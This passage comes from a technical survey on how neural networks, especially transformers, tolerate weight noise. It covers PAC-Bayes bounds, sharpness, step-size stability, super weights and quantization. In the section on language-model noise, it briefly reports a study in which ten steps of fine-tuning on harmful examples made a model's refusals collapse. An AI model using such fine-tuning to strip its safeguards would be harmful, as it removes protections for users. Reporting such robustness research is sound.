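$$\hat L(\theta) + \alpha\,\|\theta\| + \beta\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2\hat L(\theta)$$

for some nonnegative numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They state that for suitable values, the result has both a smaller norm and lower sharpness than the construction.

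Minimizing a weighted sum does not guarantee this. The learner's total cannot exceed the construction's, but one term may be larger if the other is small enough. Nor does it always help to tune $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Suppose the construction has a norm of 8 and a sharpness of 8, and there are three other interpolators:

| Interpolator | Norm | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 1 |
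| C | 7 | 7 |

Only C is both smaller and less sharp than the construction, but the learner never chooses it, whatever the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The penalties for A and B average $5.5(\alpha+\beta)$, while the penalty for C is $7(\alpha+\beta)$, so at least one of A and B always has a lower penalty than C. The learner therefore chooses a solution that is either larger or sharper than the construction.

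The objective also conflicts with the requirement of zero training loss. At weights that fit the training data exactly, the squared loss is flat to first order, so a small step of length $r$ raises it only in proportion to $r^2$ but can lower the penalties in proportion to $r$. Unless the penalties are also flat to first order there, minimizing the objective leaves some training loss.

Lintilhac and Shaikh acknowledge part of this problem. They call domination an "oracle-style structural assumption" and say that the evidence for it comes only from the tested functions. They add in a footnote that the learner may not beat the construction on both measures if the construction is already Pareto-optimal, meaning no other solution improves one measure without worsening the other. They give two reasons to think the construction is not Pareto-optimal, one of which is the rescaling of the feedforward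 layer.

The other reason is that an interpolator only has to fit the training set. A random training set is very unlikely to contain the string of all zeros or all ones, so one could remove the parts of the lookup table that handle them. This works for PARITY on 20 bits, where 8,192 random strings have a 0.8% chance of including the string of all ones, but it fails for low degrees because the table counts only the $D$ relevant bits of a component. At $D = 5$, all five bits are ones in 1 of every 32 strings, or about 256 of the 8,192 examples, so every row of the table is in use.

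Even if the construction is far from Pareto-optimal, the example with A, B and C shows that a weighted sum can miss the solutions that dominate it. A different objective avoids the problem. Fix $\sigma$ and $\lambda$ in advance, and let the learner minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_\Delta\,\hat L(\theta+\Delta) + \frac{\|\theta\|^2}{2\sigma^2\lambda}.$$

This total is the part of the PAC-Bayes inequality that depends on the weights. The learner's total is no larger than the construction's, so its bound is no larger either. This is true even if the learner has a higher norm or sharpness than the construction, or a nonzero training loss. The theorem's conclusion therefore holds for an idealized learner with the right objective, without the domination assumption.

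Real training does not minimize this objective. Lintilhac and Shaikh's networks were trained with weight decay, which penalizes the squared norm of the weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, but with no penalty on sharpness. Lintilhac and colleagues cite evidence that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to find flat solutions, especially when it uses few examples per step. This tendency may help explain the measured difference, but it does not guarantee a flat solution on a new task.

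### What a fragile construction leaves open

Together with domination, a flat construction shows that the trained network's error is low, but a sharp construction doesn't show that the error is high, because the error may be far below the upper bound it gives. For twenty components of degree 5, Lintilhac and Shaikh's construction gives a bound of 6.0, which is too high to be useful, yet the trained networks for that class were about a hundred times flatter than the construction.

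The expected loss under small noise is proportional to the trace times $\sigma^2$, so a network with a hundredth of the trace tolerates about ten times as much noise before it reaches the same loss. Using the construction to estimate the trained networks' tolerance would therefore have given a value about ten times too low.

Proving that a function has no robust solution requires a result about all weights that compute it. Hahn and Rofin prove such a result for PARITY, though only in the limit of long inputs. Showing that one construction is sensitive is not enough, because a different lookup table or a change of scale may remove much of that sensitivity.

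Training may end at a sharp solution even when a robust construction exists. Only a property of the training method or a measurement of the trained weights can rule this out.

### The dispute over sharpness and generalization

The inference also depends on the contested idea that flat solutions generalize better than sharp ones. Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make it arbitrarily sharp without changing its outputs or its error on new inputs. High sharpness by itself therefore does not imply poor generalization.

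This objection does not invalidate the PAC-Bayes bound, which is only an upper limit. An extreme rescaling raises the sharpness and the norm enough to make the bound useless, but the bound still holds. All rescaled versions compute the same function, so one can use the version with the lowest bound. The objection does apply to ranking networks by raw sharpness and to comparing a hand-built network with a trained one. Part of the hundredfold difference in Lintilhac and Shaikh's measurements may come from the construction's unbalanced scales. For ten pairs of bits, rescaling the feedforward weights by 3.4 reduces the bound on the squared gradient from 15,524 to about 2,300, nearly a factor of seven.

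In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested measures of sharpness that account for rescaling, mostly on transformers, and found that they did not correlate well with generalization. The measures often reflected training settings such as the learning rate. In several cases, sharper networks did better on data that differed from the training data. In 2025, da Silva, Dangel and Oore argued that those measures still missed some symmetries of attention, where the query and key matrices can change together without affecting any attention score. Their measure, which ignores such changes, correlated more strongly with generalization in transformers.

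Lintilhac and Shaikh's 2026 results are also mixed. In their trained networks, sharpness rose less steeply at degree 5 than the construction would lead one to expect, while the generalization gap kept growing faster than linearly. They suggest that training may produce a different kind of solution at that degree, or that the much longer training time may explain the lower sharpness.

Their experiment varied the target function, so its degree may cause both the sharpness and the gap. To test whether sharpness itself matters, one could train many networks on a single function with different batch sizes and learning rates, rescale each to its most favorable form, and check whether the flatter ones make smaller errors on new strings.

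## How trained transformers respond when their weights are perturbed

A construction can put an upper limit on a trained network's error, but only measurements on the trained weights can show how much weight noise that network tolerates. The clearest measurements come from small transformers trained on Boolean functions, because a tester can check every answer.

### Small networks that learned a known function

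Hahn and Rofin trained small encoders on PARITY, MAJORITY, FIRST and MEAN, which outputs the average of the bits written as +1 and −1. Each network had two layers, two heads and 128-entry vectors, wide enough for their theorem to apply. For every function and every length from 4 to 30 bits, they trained ten networks from different random starts and discarded those whose mean squared error stayed above 0.001.

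To measure sharpness, they added Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.02$ to all weights except the positional encodings and recorded the mean squared change in the output, on a scale where the answers are ±1. They used PyTorch, whose default initial weights for a linear layer with 128 inputs have a standard deviation of about 0.05, so this noise is substantial.

| Function | Rise in sharpness per extra bit | Correlation with length |
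|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 0.050 | 0.88 |
| MAJORITY | 0.0018 | 0.67 |
| FIRST | 0.000064 | 0.16 |
| MEAN | −0.000019 | −0.07 |

At 30 bits, the sharpness for PARITY was close to 1, the limit that the paper's theorem gives for long inputs. Noise that set every output to zero would produce a change of the same size. PARITY's slope is only 28 times MAJORITY's, although the paper describes it as two orders of magnitude above all the others. MEAN's slope is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

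The experiment used a single noise size, so it shows that $\sigma = 0.02$ destroys performance on PARITY at 30 bits but not how much smaller the noise would have to be for the answers to stay correct. It also covers only successful runs. The tests on much longer inputs used vectors reduced to four entries to save computation. In those networks, sharpness rose with length for MAJORITY and changed little for FIRST and MEAN. Training PARITY at those lengths was not feasible.

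Hahn and Rofin also tracked sharpness while networks learned PARITY on 25 bits, averaging over 39 successful runs. When the loss fell to zero, sharpness jumped and layer-norm blowup rose slightly. Weight decay then shrank the weights while the blowup grew exponentially. Sharpness fell somewhat, but even after 100,000 steps it was far above the level that networks trained on the less sensitive functions reach quickly. Sharpness ended lower without weight decay, possibly because noise of a fixed size matters less when the weights are larger.

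The optimizer therefore found a sharp solution and stayed near it. Any bias training has toward flat solutions did not prevent these networks from learning PARITY at this length.

### Training can settle on a simpler function

When several functions fit the training data, flatness may influence which one the network learns. Hahn and Rofin tested this with random functions of ten bits. They trained a transformer on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, then used it to label all of them. The function it inferred was less sensitive than the original, especially when it was trained on few strings. They then trained new transformers on all 1,024 strings, using the labels from either the original or the inferred function. Those that fit the inferred function were flatter than those that fit the original.

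Peters, Deng and colleagues (*Trapped by simplicity*, 2026) studied a related preference by adding noise to the training inputs instead of the weights. They flipped each input bit with probability $p$ but kept the original string's label, then tested whether the network had learned the original function.

Noise of this kind can make a simpler function the better answer. Suppose the target is 1 only if three particular bits are all ones, and each bit flips with probability 0.3. When the learner sees three ones, the original bits were all ones with probability $0.7^3 = 0.34$. The best guess is therefore 0, whatever the input. For a random function of many bits, Peters and colleagues show that the best predictor has an average sensitivity of about

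$$\frac{n}{\pi}\arccos\!\left(\frac{2p(1-p)}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}\right).$$

This is $n/2$ without noise, $0.43n$ at $p = 0.1$ and $0.24n$ at $p = 0.3$.

Transformers trained on 3,200 random functions, each of which depended on only five to eight of the input bits, came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings. On clean strings, they did worse the more the target function's sensitivity exceeded that of the best predictor under noise. Parities of a few bits and majorities of an odd number of bits were exceptions, because those functions are their own best predictors under noise.

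That experiment alone does not show a preference for simplicity, since the simpler function also had a lower loss. So Peters and colleagues chose a target for which a much less sensitive function did almost as well as the target on noisy data. The transformers still converged toward the simpler function. When the researchers added a loss term that rewarded sensitivity, the transformers could learn the target, but only if the term had the right strength.

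A network that has learned a simpler function than the target may tolerate weight noise well but give wrong answers even without noise. A tester should therefore compare a trained network with the target on clean strings before perturbing its weights.

### The largest stable step size

One reason training avoids some sharp solutions is that its steps are too large to settle there. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ updates the weights by

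$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

Near a minimum $\theta^*$, the gradient is approximately $H(\theta_t - \theta^*)$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the loss. The deviation $e_t = \theta_t - \theta^*$ then follows

$$e_{t+1} = (I - \eta H)\,e_t .$$

Along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step multiplies the deviation by $1 - \eta\lambda$. The deviation shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so every positive eigenvalue must satisfy

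$$\lambda < \frac{2}{\eta}.$$

If an eigenvalue is larger, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side.

In the version of Chiang and Cholak's PARITY transformer without final normalization, the output weight can be scaled so that correct answers are exactly ±1. A small relative error $\delta$ in the counting weight then changes the output by $2k|\delta|$ on a string with $k$ ones. The squared loss is therefore $4k^2\delta^2$, and its second derivative with respect to $\delta$ is $8k^2$. A typical string of length $n$ has $k = n/2$, so the second derivative is $2n^2$. The largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian is at least this large, so gradient descent cannot be stable with a step size above $1/n^2$.

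At $n = 100$, the step size limit is 0.0001. With $\eta = 0.00008$, the deviation in this one weight shrinks by a factor of 0.6 per step. With $\eta = 0.0002$, it triples per step, so an error of one millionth grows to 1% in nine steps, which is enough to make the answers unreliable. At $n = 1{,}000$, the step size would have to be below one millionth.

Training often drives sharpness up to this limit. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 finding by Cohen and colleagues that, in gradient descent on the full training set with a fixed step size, the largest eigenvalue rises until it reaches $2/\eta$. The formula also implies that reducing the step size late in training, as is common for language models, lets the weights settle at sharper solutions.

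### Minibatches and Adam

Most training estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, so the curvature along a given direction varies from step to step. Let $\lambda$ be its average, $s^2$ its variance across examples and $B$ the batch size. At an interpolator, every example has zero gradient, so this variation is the only source of noise. Along a single direction, one step multiplies the expected squared deviation by

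$$(1-\eta\lambda)^2 + \frac{\eta^2 s^2}{B},$$

which is below 1 only if

$$\lambda + \frac{s^2}{B\lambda} < \frac{2}{\eta}.$$

Small batches therefore tighten the limit, especially when the sharpness comes from a few examples. Suppose one string in 1,000 has a curvature of 1,000 and the rest have zero. The average curvature is 1, so full-batch gradient descent is stable for step sizes up to 2. The limit falls to about 0.18 with batches of 100 and to 0.002 with single examples. This condition applies to the average over many runs, so a typical run may settle even when a few diverge.

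Adam, the optimizer behind most transformers, changes the calculation in two ways. It divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, and it averages the gradients over recent steps. If the divisors stay constant and form the diagonal of a matrix $P$, the condition for full-batch training becomes

$$\lambda_{\max}(P^{-1}H) < \frac{2(1+\beta)}{(1-\beta)\,\eta},$$

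where $\beta$ is the share of the old average that Adam keeps at each step. At the usual value of 0.9, the right-hand side is $38/\eta$. Adam can therefore be stable in directions where plain gradient descent is not, because weights with large gradients take smaller steps.

However, the divisors shrink along with the gradients as the loss approaches zero, so Adam can still move each weight by about $\eta$ in one step. In the PARITY transformer with 100 positions, an error of 0.0002 in a single weight that should be zero can outweigh the signal. One Adam step could cause that error at the step size of 0.0003 that Hahn and Rofin used. Reducing the step size over time makes such jumps less likely.

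### Unstable training does not mean a fragile function

We can use the step-size limit to tell whether training would stay at a set of weights, but not whether changing the weights would break the function. In the counting example, a 1% error is enough to cancel the answer on a string with 50 ones. If we multiply the output weight by 10 and train toward ±10 instead of ±1, that 1% threshold stays the same. But the second derivative becomes 100 times as large, so the largest stable step size falls from 0.0001 to 0.000001.

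The flat steps in Lintilhac and Shaikh's lookup table give the first attention layer zero curvature, so no step size makes it unstable. But an error of about 2% in that layer can still change an answer for PARITY on 20 bits.

Rescaling the feedforward matrices also changes the eigenvalues, so gradient descent may stay at one version of a network but move away from another that computes the same function. To learn whether training would preserve a construction, a tester should run the training optimizer from the construction's weights, in addition to the noise trials.

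### Random noise in language models

Large language models can tolerate considerable random noise in their weights. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added Gaussian noise to the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, then tested the models on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests. Scores stayed almost constant until the noise reached a certain level, then collapsed. They call the stable region a basin.

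The basin's size depended on the skill and the model. In Llama and Qwen, coding failed at lower noise than general knowledge did, while refusal withstood about as much noise as general knowledge. In the Mistral model, refusal had a much smaller basin. Basins also grew with model size. In a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, performance fell smoothly, without a sudden drop.

For Qwen2.5-7B, we can say with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the refusal score unchanged at $\sigma = 0.01$. Models of this kind commonly start training with weights of standard deviation 0.02, so the noise is half as large as a typical initial weight. Across about seven billion weights, the total change has a Euclidean length of about 840.

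Part of this stability arises because the benchmarks mark each answer as right or wrong, so a model can become less confident, or word its response differently, without losing a point. When Chen and colleagues used the probabilities the model assigns to answers instead, performance changed smoothly and the flat region disappeared. A benchmark score can therefore stay flat even when the noise changes the model's computation.

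They also searched for the most harmful direction in which to change the weights, using changes of the same length as the random ones. Even the smallest change they tried made every tested ability collapse in every model. For small changes to seven billion weights, a worst-case direction can move an output about 84,000 times as far as random noise of the same length.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower dataset, can move the weights in a direction anywhere between these extremes. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to an officially fine-tuned version behaved much like a random one. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of instructions, gave a direction with a narrower basin. The model's refusals collapsed quickly along the direction produced by ten steps of training on harmful examples, while its other abilities held up.

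Chen and colleagues prove that a large basin limits the damage from any change to the weights, but only for a smoothed model that averages over noisy copies. Moving the center of the noise by a distance $r$ changes the average of any score between 0 and 1 by at most $2\Phi(r/2\sigma) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each weight. With $\sigma = 0.01$ and $r = 0.01$, the score can fall by up to 0.38. The guarantee is useful only for changes shorter than about 0.01, whereas a single draw of the noise has length 840.

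### More pretraining can make a model more sensitive

Springer and colleagues tested whether sensitivity to weight changes varies with the amount of pretraining, the initial training on general text. They pretrained small language models on 4 to 128 billion tokens (units of text such as words or parts of words). Their main results come from a model with 30 million parameters, not counting its embeddings. The largest training run used more than 4,000 tokens per parameter, compared with a common recommendation of about 20.

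They then added Gaussian noise to the weights. The noise in each layer was proportional to the size of that layer's initial weights, so models with different budgets received the same noise. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

At any fixed noise level, perplexity rose more in models with more pretraining. More pretraining also improved the unperturbed models, so at first the perturbed versions improved too. Beyond a certain amount of pretraining, the growing sensitivity outweighed this improvement and the perturbed models got worse. This happened earlier when the noise was larger.

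The small models showed the same pattern after fine-tuning, and Springer and colleagues found signs of it in a larger one. After instruction tuning, OLMo-1B scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, when it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens rather than 2.3 trillion. The researchers did not see the effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so it may depend on model size or appear only with more data.

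The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from one training run and had different learning rates, which confounds comparisons between them. The small models avoid this problem because each finished its own schedule with a learning rate of zero. However, noise scaled to the size of the initial weights can be larger or smaller relative to the trained weights, depending on how training changed their size.

The Hessian trace explains only part of the increase in loss. Springer and colleagues changed the weights of three small models along a random direction and compared the actual loss with the quadratic approximation that the trace relies on. The two agreed for small changes, but for larger ones the actual loss was much higher. The same happened along a fine-tuning direction. Trained language models therefore have to be tested with noise of the relevant size, just as hand-built transformers do.

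### Single weights that can ruin a model

Random noise changes every weight a little, so it can fail to reveal weights whose removal would be disastrous. Yu and colleagues identified individual weights of this kind in 2025 and called them super weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that setting the published super weights to zero raised perplexity by orders of magnitude in OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

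In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. The model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so its predictions were hardly better than guessing a token at random. Yet its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. An answer counts as correct if the model gives it a higher probability than the other three choices, which can still happen when the model can no longer write sensible text. In OLMo-1B, accuracy dropped from 60.7% to 27.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

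Super weights matter because they produce very large activations, or spikes. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 text samples. The spikes occur in the last matrix of the feedforward layer, the counterpart of $W_2$. Size alone does not identify super weights. When Subramanian and colleagues set the largest weights in five other models to zero, they found no measurable effect.

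Small changes to a few important weights can also greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 largest weights of OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy, and accuracy fell to 25.3%. As a control, they trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the feedforward matrices that contain most of the largest weights, and accuracy rose to 64.2%.

Their training settings allow a rough estimate of how far the 100 weights moved. Three passes through the data took about 420 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. Even if every step moved each weight by the full learning rate in the same direction, no weight would have moved by much more than 0.04, and the total change would have a length of about 0.4. Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.01$ on all 1.28 billion weights would have a length of about 360.

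A model can pass a test with Gaussian noise and still depend on a few weights. Noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ has practically no chance of reducing a weight of size 1 to zero, because that would take a change of 100 standard deviations. To detect the dependence, a tester has to delete or change those weights deliberately, as with the counting and canceling weights in a hand-built transformer.

### Low-bit weights and hardware faults

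Large outliers also make it harder to store weights in few bits. Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a small number of values, and four bits allow 16. Suppose the weights in a matrix lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and the 16 values are evenly spaced over that range. The spacing is 0.013, and the rounding error has a standard deviation of about 0.004. With eight bits, the standard deviation is about 0.0002.

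Now suppose the matrix also contains one weight of size 2. If the same 16 values have to cover −2 to 2, they are 0.27 apart, and the two nearest zero are ±0.13. Every ordinary weight is rounded to one of these two, so the matrix loses nearly all its information. Setting the outlier to zero would avoid this but could ruin the model if the outlier is a super weight. Two common remedies are to store outliers separately at higher precision and to give each small group of weights its own range.

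Activations have outliers too. Subramanian and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Dettmers and colleagues that a few activation entries in large language models are far larger than the rest, and that quantization must preserve them to maintain quality.

Hand-written weights also need a number format that represents zero exactly, even if a trained model could do without one. An evenly spaced grid of 16 values between −0.1 and 0.1 does not include zero, so it would turn every zero weight into ±0.0067. That error is more than 30 times what a critical zero weight in the PARITY transformer can tolerate at 100 positions.

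Hardware faults can cause much larger errors because they can flip any bit of a stored number. In a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping a bit of the mantissa, which holds the digits, changes an ordinary value by at most half. Flipping a bit of the exponent, which sets the scale, can change it far more. If the highest exponent bit flips, 0.02 becomes about $7 \times 10^{36}$. Many constructions are filled with zeros and ones, and the same fault turns 0 into 2 and 1 into infinity.

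*GoldenTransformer* (Howard, 2025) reports a small experiment that flipped mantissa bits in ten layers of GPT-2, one layer at a time, and repeated the test with 30 random seeds on 100 short lines of text. Perplexity rose significantly for only one layer. With ten layers tested at the 95% level, chance alone would produce at least one such result about 40% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the layer is unusually sensitive. The experiment also did not flip exponent bits, where a single fault can do the most damage.

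Howard also reports that randomly corrupting the weights in any one of ten layers significantly lowered the accuracy of DistilBERT, a smaller language model. But DistilBERT has only six layers, and the test used only 50 reviews, so these results cannot be used to estimate fault tolerance.

### Comparing a language model with a construction

The results for language models cover very different changes and measures:

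| Work | Model | Change to the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.01 | Refusal score unchanged in over 90% of directions |
| Subramanian and colleagues | OLMo-1B | Super weights set to zero | ARC-Easy accuracy from 60.7% to 27.0% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | OLMo-7B | Super weights set to zero | ARC-Easy accuracy from 73.3% to 60.5% |
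| Subramanian and colleagues | OLMo-1B | Training of the 100 largest weights only | ARC-Easy accuracy from 60.7% to 25.3% |
| Howard | GPT-2 | Flipped mantissa bits | Significant rise in perplexity in one of ten layers |

None of these tests checks whether a model gives the right answer on every input, which is what a hand-built construction is meant to guarantee. Language models make mistakes even without noise, so researchers measure how much noise changes their performance on a sample of text or questions. If a perturbed model answers 1,000 random questions without a new error, its rate of new errors is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Across all strings of 20 bits, a rate of 0.3% would still allow about 3,100 wrong answers, whereas a single wrong answer is enough to show that a construction is incorrect.

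The noise levels are not directly comparable either. When a matrix with noise $\sigma$ on every entry multiplies a vector $y$, each output entry has an error of about $\sigma\|y\|$. A normalized vector with $d$ entries has length $\sqrt d$, so at $\sigma = 0.01$ the error is about 0.05 for a construction with 22-entry vectors and 0.64 for a language model with 4,096-entry vectors. The wider model's weights may also produce larger signals, so the error relative to the signal is more informative.

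A trained transformer and a hand-built one can be compared directly if they compute the same Boolean function at the same input length. Both should first answer every string correctly, and the tester should balance the scales of their layers before adding noise. The tester can then raise the noise level $\sigma$ in both and record when the first string fails and when average accuracy starts to fall. These two thresholds should be reported separately, because a trained network may keep its average accuracy at a noise level where it already gets some strings wrong.
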